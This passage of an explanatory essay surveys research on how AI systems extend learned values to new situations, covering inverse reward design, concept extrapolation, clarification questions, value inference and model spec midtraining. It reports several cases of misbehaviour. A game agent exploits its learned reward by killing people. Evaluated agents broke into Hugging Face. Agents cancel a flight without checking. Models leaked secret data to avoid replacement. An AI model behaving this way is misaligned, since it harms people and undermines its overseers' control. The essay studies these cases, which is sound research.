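The objection is weak when every sensible way of reflecting leads to the same answer. However long Ben reflected, he would still want the tuna and would not care about the length of the blockchain. Reflection could therefore expose many of the failures researchers have produced so far, if somebody thinks to ask. But careful and well-informed people might never agree about the rights of surviving Neanderthals, and a designer who called one answer correct would be taking a side.

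## Recognising a new situation and acting under uncertainty

A machine whose training fits several different values can act without settling on one of them. It first has to notice that it is in a new situation. Then it can work out which action would be best under each value and act freely where they agree. Where they disagree, it can ask someone or choose an action that is tolerable under all of them.

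### A written reward as evidence

This approach works even when a designer has written the reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a rule that gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass. The rule works well on her training map, which has no lava, and she forgets that lava might exist. A robot that takes the rule literally will give lava some arbitrary score. If that score is 0, the robot will rate lava above grass.

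Inverse reward design treats the rule as evidence of what Alice wants, but only for the map she wrote it for:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · R(w̃; w, M))

Here w̃ is the rule Alice wrote, w is what she really wants, M is the training map, and R is the true reward a robot would expect to earn on M by following w̃. This is Boltzmann rationality again, except that Alice chooses between rules she could write. Suppose she could write "avoid grass" or "seek grass", the right rule earns 1 more than the wrong one on her map, and β is 1. She then writes the right one 73% of the time, so reading "avoid grass" multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by 2.7. A rule that punishes lava and a rule that rewards it would earn the same on a map without lava, so what Alice wrote doesn't change the odds between them.

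Now suppose the robot has a choice of two routes on a new map, and considers three possible values for a square of lava.

| Route to the target | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four squares of dirt and two of lava | −8.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Five squares of dirt and three of grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The literal robot drives through the lava. Being uncertain doesn't save the other robot if it simply maximises its expected reward, because the lava route still averages 1.4 if the three values are equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it pick the route with the best worst case, and it goes round. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues also guard against the worst case, but over training situations in which the designer already knows the correct reward.)

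Worst-case planning needs a reference point because its answer can depend on which outcome is scored as zero. If standing still scores zero under every reading, the robot moves only when moving is better under all of them. In a preliminary test, the best reference point was the average of what the robot would have encountered on the training map, which makes the robot favour routes like the ones it was designed for.

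The main experiment used test maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a lava detector, and it also did well when it had only 50 noisy measurements of each square. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target. The cautious robot had to infer the reward from routes planned over the classifier's labels, which made it harder to find a reward that fitted those routes and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

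The last column of the table shows the drawback of caution. The robot would have avoided the unfamiliar squares even if they had been gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. They also point out that the method works only if the robot's list of possible rewards includes something close to the true one.

### Producing the alternatives

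Alice's robot has a short list of terrains and is uncertain only about the value of each. Concept extrapolation is an attempt to generate the alternatives for systems that have no such list, such as a network trained on pictures. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. The method is meant to solve "model splintering", the paper's term for what happens when the features a system relied on shift as the world changes.

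In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of a system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Either the face or the word is enough to sort them. The system then sees new, unlabelled pictures in which the face and word disagree. These show that the two features can vary independently, so the system produces one candidate reward for each. The new pictures matter because a training set usually contains far too many features to consider separately. If every training image is a zero above a zero or a one above a one, each curve of each digit could be the basis for the label. Seeing a zero above a one gives the system a reason to separate the top digit from the bottom one and ignore the other features.

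Armstrong and colleagues describe an earlier method, DivDis, that trains one network with several outputs and penalises outputs whose predictions on unlabelled data are strongly related. Their own algorithm is proprietary, which makes it harder for others to assess. In CoinRun, it found two candidate goals, "get the coin" and "go to the right", from the opening moments of 50 new levels, without any rewards. An agent that pursued the average of the two, with no help from a person, got the coin in 65% of levels, compared with 59% for the standard agent and 72% once a person had chosen between the goals. Averaging therefore gave about half the improvement that came from asking a person.

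Caution works in CoinRun because an agent can satisfy both possible goals by collecting the coin and then running to the end. The assistant can't do the same for Ben, who may want tuna or may want blue cans, because his holiday shop sells only red cans of tuna and blue cans of sardines. Each choice is worthless under one reading, so the assistant should ask him.

Armstrong suggests that when readings compete only for resources, a machine could give each one diminishing returns, for instance by adding up logarithms. Suppose it has ten hours to divide between two projects, either of which might be the one that matters. Splitting the hours equally scores log 5 + log 5, or 3.2, while a nine-to-one split scores 2.2. This method doesn't help when one reading is the exact opposite of the other.

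Armstrong regards asking a human as a stopgap for today's systems. He thinks it is harder to include the right interpretation among the candidates. That seems correct, since neither asking a human nor compromising between candidates will help if all of them are wrong.

### Armstrong's programme

In 2026, Armstrong proposed a research programme on value generalisation, which he wants to run as a company or a dedicated research organisation. He distinguishes three ways in which a system can extend what it has learned. In naive generalisation, the system applies its existing concepts unchanged. For example, an image classifier that has seen wolves only on snow may call a husky a wolf because the background is white. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so the good judgement comes from them. In explicit generalisation, the system has its own mechanism for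 extending concepts, and oversight is useful but not essential.

The programme aims for the explicit kind in three stages:

1. The system recognises when it has left the territory its values were trained for, and stops. Every situation is new in some way, so it has to pick out novelty that could matter to the values.
2. It works out which values and concepts apply, which lets it ask a question that a person can usefully answer.
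3. It extends the values correctly with less and less help.

The assistant in the last section pressed a woman to meet her friends in a restaurant during a pandemic. After the first stage, it would notice that the pandemic might affect her plans and stop. After the second, it would ask whether she would rather protect her health or see her friends in person. After the third, it would suggest a video call.

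Armstrong thinks language models are already good at weighing up concepts but bad at choosing them. He tested Claude Fable 5 with a variation on the story of Diogenes, who answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, someone grabs a small, pale, rather stupid "fellow" by the neck and denies that it is human. The model recognised the allusion and recommended using a plucked bird, but its answer didn't raise the possibility that the fellow was a plucked bird. This is weak evidence, because the prompt was designed to mislead and many people would miss the trick. One critic also pointed out that the model had only a few words to go on, whereas Plato's audience could see the chicken.

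### A reward function that corrects itself

Armstrong has published a worked example that uses a simple video game. People fleeing danger enter from the left, and the player has to get them off the right-hand side of the screen before they die. One command makes the person in front drill through an obstacle. The other blows that person up, which clears some obstacles but also kills anyone nearby. A yellow bar grows with each rescue, and a large frowning face appears after each explosion to show the player that blowing someone up was a mistake.

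A human first plays several games, and a network learns to recognise rescues from the frames just before and after them. The network is almost perfectly accurate on recordings not used in training, but it has mostly learned to detect the yellow bar growing, which is easier to recognise than a person walking to safety.

A second system then practises the game to maximise this learned reward. It learns to blow up everyone it can, because an explosion pastes a big yellow face across the bar, which the network scores more highly than a rescue.

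To detect the error, the agent collects the high-scoring moments from its own play and compares them with the rescues in the human's recordings. A classifier can tell the two apart almost immediately but takes longer to tell early levels from late ones, so the agent's successes differ from the human's by more than levels normally differ from each other. This could mean that the reward is wrong or that the agent has found a cleverer way to save people. The agent could then show someone both sets of pictures and ask which explanation is right.

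Instead, it retrains the reward network with its own high-scoring moments added as examples of low reward. An agent trained on the corrected reward drills constantly and saves nearly everyone. The classifier can't easily tell that agent's successes from the human's.

The agent still doesn't know which of the two reward functions is right, so Armstrong tried several compromises. Maximising the worse of the two scores saved almost everyone. A plain average gave unstable, middling results, and giving the original reward twice the weight was disastrous. Averaging had worked in CoinRun, where the agent could pursue both goals, but here the agent couldn't both rescue people and blow them up.

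A reader who reran the code found that the correction had changed the agent's behaviour but not what the network responded to. The network's response to the bar growing on its own rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, and it gave almost no reward for a rescue in which the bar stayed still. Recordings of the game could not have fixed this, because every rescue in the game moves the bar. Adding as few as 40 edited pictures of rescues with a frozen bar, labelled as good, taught the network to respond to the rescue itself, but somebody had to know that the bar was the problem in order to make them.

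Another weakness of the error test is that it flags any success that looks unlike the human's, so a wonderful outcome the human never achieved would look as suspicious as an explosion.

### Whether current models already have the ability

Armstrong bases his case for the programme on two claims about current AI. The first is that language models lack "strong generalisation", by which he means the mix of abilities that lets people pursue their goals in unfamiliar situations without losing track of what is going on. He thinks the models mostly recombine their training data and pass benchmarks by finding simpler patterns. The second is that larger models and more data won't reliably produce strong generalisation of values.

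The first claim looks too strong as a general description of AI in late 2026. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, with proofs that weren't in any training data. Armstrong also argued that fully autonomous cars don't exist because their software can't cope consistently with novelty. But Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, 2026). The same report does describe failures closer to what he has in mind. California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

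Success in mathematics is weak evidence of success with values, though, because a machine can check a proof but has no comparable test for a value. A better test of the first stage of the programme is whether models recognise when they should not act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the model should do as asked. The other version contains a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that makes going ahead wrong. A model that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

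These models have since had stronger successors, and ordinary progress might close the gap. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't. A model that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version. Newer Gemini and Claude models were better at holding back than older ones, by 22 and 13 points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back. Armstrong therefore seems right that this kind of judgement doesn't automatically improve with skill. But the gains by Gemini and Claude suggest that developers can improve it without the special mechanism he wants to build.

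The tests also involve everyday office work with something missing or wrong. They don't include situations that no human has ever faced, and nobody has good data on those. One critic of the programme expects models to handle such situations about as well as people would. The critic thinks a model trained on a vast amount of human writing picks up human ways of extending values, including a tendency to become unsure where people would.

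Armstrong replies to arguments of this kind that a system can work out what people would want without pursuing it. A case from July 2026 supports him. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. They were very capable in an unfamiliar situation, but nobody wanted what they did.

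Armstrong says the programme does not depend on the first claim. He thinks the programme becomes more urgent if models do start to generalise strongly, because developers would need to build in value generalisation before the models grow much more capable.

### A method that also makes AI more capable

Armstrong admits that the research is dangerous, since he doubts anyone can build a system that generalises only values. To extend "smiling" to "happiness", a machine has to learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and what people report, and how someone could change one of these without the others. A machine that can do this for happiness can do it for any other goal, including a harmful one.

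Armstrong's defence is that AI can become very powerful without explicit generalisation but can't become aligned with human values without it. Someone will therefore have to solve the problem eventually, and it is safer to do so while systems are weak enough to control. If ordinary training turns out to be good enough, this defence fails, and the research adds risk for little benefit. The models of late 2026 are also hardly weak, so the safest time may already have passed. Outsiders can't easily judge how promising the methods are, since Armstrong has kept some details private, partly because of the danger.

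### When to ask

A machine that stopped at everything unfamiliar would be useless. A simple rule is to ask when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of interrupting the user. Suppose interrupting Ben does 0.05 units of harm and there is a 1% chance that a change of packaging signals something he cares about. If a mistake would do 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 and the assistant should buy the can without asking. If he has a serious fish allergy and a mistake would do 100 units, the expected harm is 1 and it should ask. This assumes that Ben's answer would prevent the mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a related rule, under which an agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use its tools better.

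Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to ask when unsure either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method instead rewards a question according to how much the reply raises the log-probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer. A question whose reply raises the probability from 10% to 80% gets a reward of 2.1, while one whose reply raises it to 12% gets 0.2. A further reward or penalty teaches the model when to ask. The method needs training examples with known answers, which is reasonable for questions of fact but much harder when nobody has yet worked out how a value applies to the case.

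Armstrong hopes that each answer will teach a machine more about its user, so that its questions become rarer. However, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must ask for help at a linear rate or risk catastrophe. An agent working ten times as long therefore needs to ask about ten times as many questions. If that applies to everyday assistants, people can't expect the interruptions to become rarer.

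The timing of a question matters too. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Models were also no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only involved writing a report. A sensible assistant would be more careful when making changes, since a bad report is usually easier to fix than a cancelled flight.

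Novelty is a harder problem when a machine doesn't notice it, because the machine will then put the probability of a mistake near zero and never ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, with different pieces of information removed from the instructions. It also estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if every question they asked had led to complete instructions.

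| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions were answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is a little unfair to the agents, since Huang and colleagues marked them against restrictions that the instructions no longer mentioned. But people leave their values unstated in the same way. An agent without a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, whereas an agent that doesn't know about a constraint can still finish the job, so nothing prompts it to ask whether it should.

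How often agents ask questions also depends heavily on the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. With one program, agents asked a question in about 27% of the runs with unclear or missing information, compared with 9% to 11% for the other three. Developers can evidently get the same models to ask more often, but being generally more willing to ask won't help an agent much if it can't tell which rule it is about to break.

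Models often fail to stop even after spotting a warning sign. In some of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model could discover the reason to stop only after starting work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the model carried on after the reason had appeared in the output of one of its tools.

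## Predicting unseen values from known ones

Nobody can list everything they care about in advance, and an agent that doesn't know about a constraint has no reason to ask about it. A machine that could infer unstated values from known ones would know better when to ask. De Font-Reaulx argues that such inference is possible because people's values depend on one another.

The argument has three premises. First, people value many outcomes because those outcomes serve more basic values. Second, how much they value such an outcome depends on how much they believe it serves those values. Third, a machine can learn both the basic values and the beliefs. If all three are true, the machine can calculate someone's attitude to an outcome they have never faced or mentioned.

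De Font-Reaulx supports the first premise with an example from David Hume. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. For the third premise, de Font-Reaulx relies on Bayesian theory of mind, a family of computer models that explain a person's actions as attempts to get what they want, given what they believe. We can use the same reasoning to infer one value from another. We are sure that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom because we assume that he values his health and knows that scorpions sting.

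### The impact formula

De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, meaning what it is worth to the person apart from its effects, and each xᵢ is another outcome that o makes more or less likely. The impact of o on x is the expected value with o minus the expected value without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x | o) + V(¬x) · P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) · P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) · P(¬x | ¬o)]

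The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own estimates. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 0.25 to 0.05. Her expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −25 without it, so vaccination is worth +20 to her. If she also dislikes needles, giving vaccination an intrinsic value of −3, its total value to her is +17.

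If Miriam were already immune, the vaccine would make no difference, so its impact would be 0. The usual calculation in reinforcement learning scores a situation by everything that follows, so it gives being vaccinated the same value whether or not Miriam was already immune.

The probabilities have to describe effects, not associations. People who get flu shots may also wash their hands more, and the benefits of handwashing should not be counted as benefits of the shot. De Font-Reaulx's formula therefore compares what would happen if someone brought o about with what would happen otherwise. The outcomes in the sum also must not overlap. If the −100 for flu already includes a week off work, adding the week separately would count it twice.

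A machine with these numbers can calculate the value to Miriam of things she has never come across. If she would expect a new nasal spray to cut her risk from 0.25 to 0.10, it is worth 15 to her. A new strain that raised her risk to 0.75 would be worth −50.

### What a plain utility function leaves out

Suppose Ben also values vaccination at 20, but only because his employer pays a bonus for it. If they both learn that this year's vaccine doesn't work, its value to Miriam falls to 0, ignoring the discomfort of the injection, while its value to Ben stays at 20. A utility function records how much each person values vaccination but not why, so it can't be used to predict this difference.

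De Font-Reaulx's criticism of inverse reinforcement learning for losing this information seems a little harsh, because the machine that watched Ann cycle to work could predict her choice in a new town. It had learned how much she minded extra minutes and traffic, not just how much she valued each route. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the basic tools. The harder problem is finding out which outcomes are basic. Together, the two kinds of change that Skalse and colleagues found undetectable can turn a dislike of flu into a liking for vaccination without changing anything Miriam does in her present circumstances.

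### How far known values reach

Every chain of reasons ends in a basic value, which the formula can't supply. We can't tell from Miriam's fear of flu whether she wants tigers to survive for their own sake. A machine may not be able to work backwards from her opinions to her values either, because the same opinion can rest on different values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes two people who agreed that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation but had different priorities. One of them, from Singapore, cared most about whether information is accurate and checkable.

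How much the method saves depends on how many basic values people have and how much their other values follow from them. Survey data provide some evidence about this. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and trust. They gave language models up to 200 statements expressing one person's views and had the models predict that person's answers to other questions.

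| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, given 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% |
| Small model trained on survey answers | 74.7% |

The known values helped, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still did slightly worse than a baseline that gave everyone the most popular answer. The best results came from learning which answers tend to go together. De Font-Reaulx doubts that such statistical methods can handle unprecedented outcomes. This survey can't test this, because thousands of people had already answered every question in it.

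*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by hiding all of a person's answers in one of 13 areas, such as religion or migration, and having a model predict them from the other 12 and some demographic facts. The model was right 57.4% of the time when given written summaries of the person's values, and 52.1% when given a list of statements. With nothing hidden, it scored 90.8%. Economic values were among the hardest to predict, at 46.3%. Current methods can evidently infer only a limited amount about a person's values in one area from their values in others, though a survey also leaves out most of the beliefs that the formula requires.

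Even a perfect method would fall short of 100% accuracy, because people don't always give the same answer twice. *Digital twins* are models set up to answer as particular people would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions had predicted held-back answers with 72% accuracy. That was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But the twins largely failed to mimic the same people in new studies.

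None of these studies tests the impact formula itself. *Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer, but it studies the preferences of language models, not people. In each of its 20 small scenarios, two starting situations lead to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. It tests whether a model values each starting situation according to how likely each ending is. More capable models fitted this pattern better. Researchers could run the same test on people.

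### Beliefs are hard to learn too

A machine can't work out how much Miriam minds the flu just from the fact that she values vaccination at 20. She may value flu at −100 and think the vaccine lowers her risk by 0.2, or value it at −40 and think the vaccine lowers her risk by 0.5. If she thinks a mask lowers her risk by 0.1, wearing one is worth 10 to her in the first case and 4 in the second. The machine therefore needs separate evidence about her beliefs.

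Behaviour may not provide enough information to infer a person's beliefs. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), a classifier identified AI agents' goals from their actions with 98% to 100% accuracy, but their "belief systems" with at most 34%. These belief systems were general outlooks such as "Lawful Neutral", so the result is only weak evidence about specific beliefs like Miriam's about vaccines.

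Beliefs also depend on values, so people do not simply form beliefs first and then work out what to want. *Integrating sociocultural theories to inform public health response* (Wolsko and Marino, 2025) reports a survey of 1,025 unvaccinated American adults about COVID-19 in the winter of 2020–21. Individualism, a preference for personal freedom over regulation by society, was the strongest predictor of their answers. More individualistic people were less likely to plan to get vaccinated, and they also thought the virus was less dangerous and had less trust in the safety of the vaccines. A machine that knew only that these people valued their health, and assumed they held average beliefs, would have misjudged many of them.

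*Predicting COVID-19 and Influenza Vaccination Confidence and Uptake in the United States* found that people's intentions to get a flu vaccine also depended on what they thought others did and approved of, and strongly on whether they had been vaccinated before. The formula could include friends' approval as another outcome, but a fair test has to fix the list of outcomes in advance, because adding outcomes afterwards can make the formula fit any choice.

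The formula can predict what someone wants even when their beliefs are false, because it uses the person's own probabilities. It can also show how much depends on a false belief. Suppose the smoker who thinks that smoking is harmless gets 10 units of pleasure from it, a serious illness is worth −500, and smoking actually raises the probability of illness by 0.1. The formula gives smoking a value of +10 with the smoker's beliefs and −40 with accurate ones. A plain utility function would contain only the +10.

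### Rules and loyalties

Some values may not come from calculations about outcomes. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains as they read statements such as "You believe in God" and "You are a Pepsi drinker". They later offered participants up to $100 per statement to sign a document contradicting their values. The values that people refused to sell were associated with more activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules. Months later, participants explained 73% of their choices on these values as a matter of right and wrong, compared with 28% for the values they had been willing to sell.

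This is suggestive at best, because a brain region can have several functions and some people may have wanted more than $100. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* reviews later brain studies that support the same conclusion, but the participants in the most direct one were chosen for their extreme views.

The formula can represent a rule against betraying friends by giving betrayal a very low intrinsic value (leaving aside whether any number is low enough). But a machine would still need to identify which unfamiliar actions count as betrayal. Information about what those actions cause may not be enough for this, and the machine would also need a way to judge which actions are alike.

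### A human sense of similarity

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a machine learns values better if it judges similarity as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Volunteers scored each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were.

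Wynn and colleagues then gave a simple learning program a fixed table of similarities. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received a score close to the volunteers' average. It could practise on only 25 of the actions. In a second phase it chose among the other 25, with no further learning.

A simplified version shows why it matters how similarity is measured. Suppose the program is given a score of 10 for stealing the quarter and 80 for paying for a coffee. It must predict the score for refusing to pay the taxi driver, which people might rate as 0.9 similar to the theft and 0.1 similar to buying the coffee. Weighting the known scores by similarity gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80, or 17. Measuring similarity by the length of the descriptions would instead put the unpaid taxi closer to the coffee and give a much higher score.

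Wynn and colleagues ran this comparison. The table shows results for the unfamiliar actions. A bad choice is one that volunteers scored below 50.

| Quality | Average score, human similarity | Average score, length similarity | Bad choices, human similarity | Bad choices, length similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 85.4 | 51.1 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 71.9 | 47.9 | 75 | 547 |
| Morality | 71.3 | 51.6 | 18 | 438 |
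| Compassion | 57.5 | 39.6 | 410 | 562 |

Human similarity also made practice safer. While learning about morality, the program made 38 bad choices with human similarity and 594 with length.

Length is a weak baseline, though. The program that used it did slightly worse on unfamiliar actions even when its task was to pick long descriptions. A better test used similarity ratings from 20 language models, which agreed with people's ratings to different degrees. The closer the agreement, the better the program generally did on unfamiliar actions, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for morality. Agreement about how the unfamiliar actions resembled the practised ones mattered most. Difficulty was the exception among the ten qualities, perhaps because how hard an action is depends on who is doing it.

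Some of the benefit may have come from moral judgements hidden in the similarity ratings. People asked to compare theft with an unpaid taxi fare may rate them as similar partly because both are wrong. All 50 actions were fairly ordinary, and the scores were averages from American internet users, so the experiment shows little about one person's values or about unprecedented situations. When Wynn and colleagues had nine chatbots play the same game, most made fewer than one immoral choice on average, so the task was already too easy for the language models of 2024.

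Later work suggests that similarity still matters in language models, but that models can measure it differently from people. People easily distinguish a morally good action from a grammatically good sentence or a valuable object, but *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate these kinds of goodness. A learner built on such a model might rate a theft more favourably because its description was well written.

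*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how training language models on one value at a time changed their adherence to other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the effect, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the two values predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.45. This second measure helps developers predict how a model will extend a value, but people might extend it differently.

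Even a sense of similarity that exactly matches people's can mislead when a new case looks like an old one but has different effects. For example, an aeroplane flying over a farmer's land resembles a trespasser on foot, but it doesn't trample the crops.

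## Teaching the reasons behind choices

Researchers have tried teaching machines the reasons for choices as well as the choices themselves, because a machine that knew the reason for a choice would have a better idea of which new cases resemble it. For example, a farmer who objects to trespassers because he dislikes being watched might also object to an aeroplane overhead, but a farmer who objects only because they trample the crops would have no reason to.

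### A reason for each comparison

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison in its training shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. Colour predicts these choices as well as size does, so the robot may learn to look for red boxes, much as Ben's assistant might look for blue cans.

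Their method, ReCouPLe, attaches a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which ReCouPLe treats as a direction. A second network turns each clip of the robot into a list of the same length, φ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that lies along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ

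A third list, θ, represents the robot's instructions, and the reward is φ∥ · θ + φ⊥ · θ. Training pushes the first term to predict the person's choice by itself. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second term to be equal for the two clips.

Suppose an ordinary reward model gives one point for a large box and one for a red box. The large red box scores 2 and the small blue one 0, which fits the person's choice. If the colours are swapped, both boxes score 1 and the robot has to guess. ReCouPLe penalises the point for red because colour is unrelated to the stated reason, and training compensates by giving 2 points for size. The large blue box then scores 2 and the small red one 0.

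This assumes that the network already represents "larger" as a matter of size, which the formula doesn't guarantee. The network could use the "larger" direction to record redness. In the experiment, this would have caused errors in training, because the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to put it somewhere. The shared reason helped the network learn what the two tasks had in common. At Ben's usual shop, nothing would correct this kind of error. If he said "because it's tuna" about every blue can, a network that had never seen tuna might learn that "tuna" means blue.

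Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models by swapping the colours. On the picking task, ReCouPLe preferred the correct clip 82% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary model trained on the same comparisons. ReCouPLe still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. The gap was wider when the models used camera images, with ReCouPLe at 71% and the ordinary model at 17%. Training on four tasks instead of two raised these figures to 96% and 53%. On a new task similar to its training tasks, ReCouPLe had a smaller lead, at 66% to 55%.

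All of this took place in simulation, and a program that knew the true reward wrote the reasons, so they were always correct. The reasons people give are less reliable. The participants who ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting help with writing hardly acted on it, so a robot that believed them would do worse than one that had never asked for their reasons.

### Working out the reason

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the reason behind a demonstration. For example, someone might show a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The language model compares the demonstration with movements the person did not prefer and writes a short description of the intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters a new object, the language model judges whether the object serves that intent. If it does, the robot treats the object as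 a paintbrush and applies the reward function it has already learned. Otherwise, the robot treats the object as irrelevant.

The robot therefore packs modelling clay, which doesn't look like a paintbrush or have a similar name. A method that matches objects by appearance would choose a dish scrubber, and one that matches them by name would choose a toothbrush.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT in four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often it correctly predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. It was about 20% better than the next best method at packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better in two simpler tasks. It also chose sensibly on a real robot arm. A version that used the same language model without the inferred intent overlooked many relevant objects, so the language model's general knowledge does not explain all of the improvement.

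A paintbrush fits both "pack painting supplies" and "pack art supplies", but clay fits only the second. GIFT has to guess how broad the intent is, and it doesn't ask for clarification when it is unsure. Even a correctly inferred intent has to be extended to new cases, and people can disagree about those. Amin and colleagues count a tablet with a stylus as an art supply, but many parents wouldn't pack one.

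### Documents about a model's values

Chatbot developers face the same ambiguity on a larger scale. They often write a model specification, or constitution, describing how a model should behave. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, targeted set of examples of that behaviour. But the examples may fit several descriptions of how to behave.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the ambiguity before fine-tuning. They added a midtraining stage in which the model trained on a large and varied set of machine-written documents about its specification and the reasons behind it. The work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and its fellowship programme.

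In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or because they just like cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. For each specification, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents about it.

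Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents but no cheese examples showed these values less strongly. The documents determined which value the examples stood for, whereas nothing in the training of Langosco and colleagues' maze agent determined whether it should collect lines or yellow objects.

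A more serious test put models in charge of a company's email. Each model discovered that it might be replaced, and it could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secret data. The models had been fine-tuned only on short conversations, none of which involved email tasks or a threat of replacement. The table shows how often two models took the harmful option.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
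|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The situation was new to the models, but Li and colleagues had written the specification to give guidance on its subject, self-preservation. The specification explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The result is useful because it shows that a model can act on an explanation it learned from documents, but it does not show what happens when the explanation does not address the problem.

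Midtraining also let Qwen2.5 reach a similar level of good behaviour with about 40 times less fine-tuning data. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less when the fine-tuning examples contained no written-out reasoning and 10 times less when they did. These figures exclude the 41 million tokens (words or parts of words) of midtraining documents. But a program can write those documents once people have written the specification, so the reduction still matters if human judgement is scarce.

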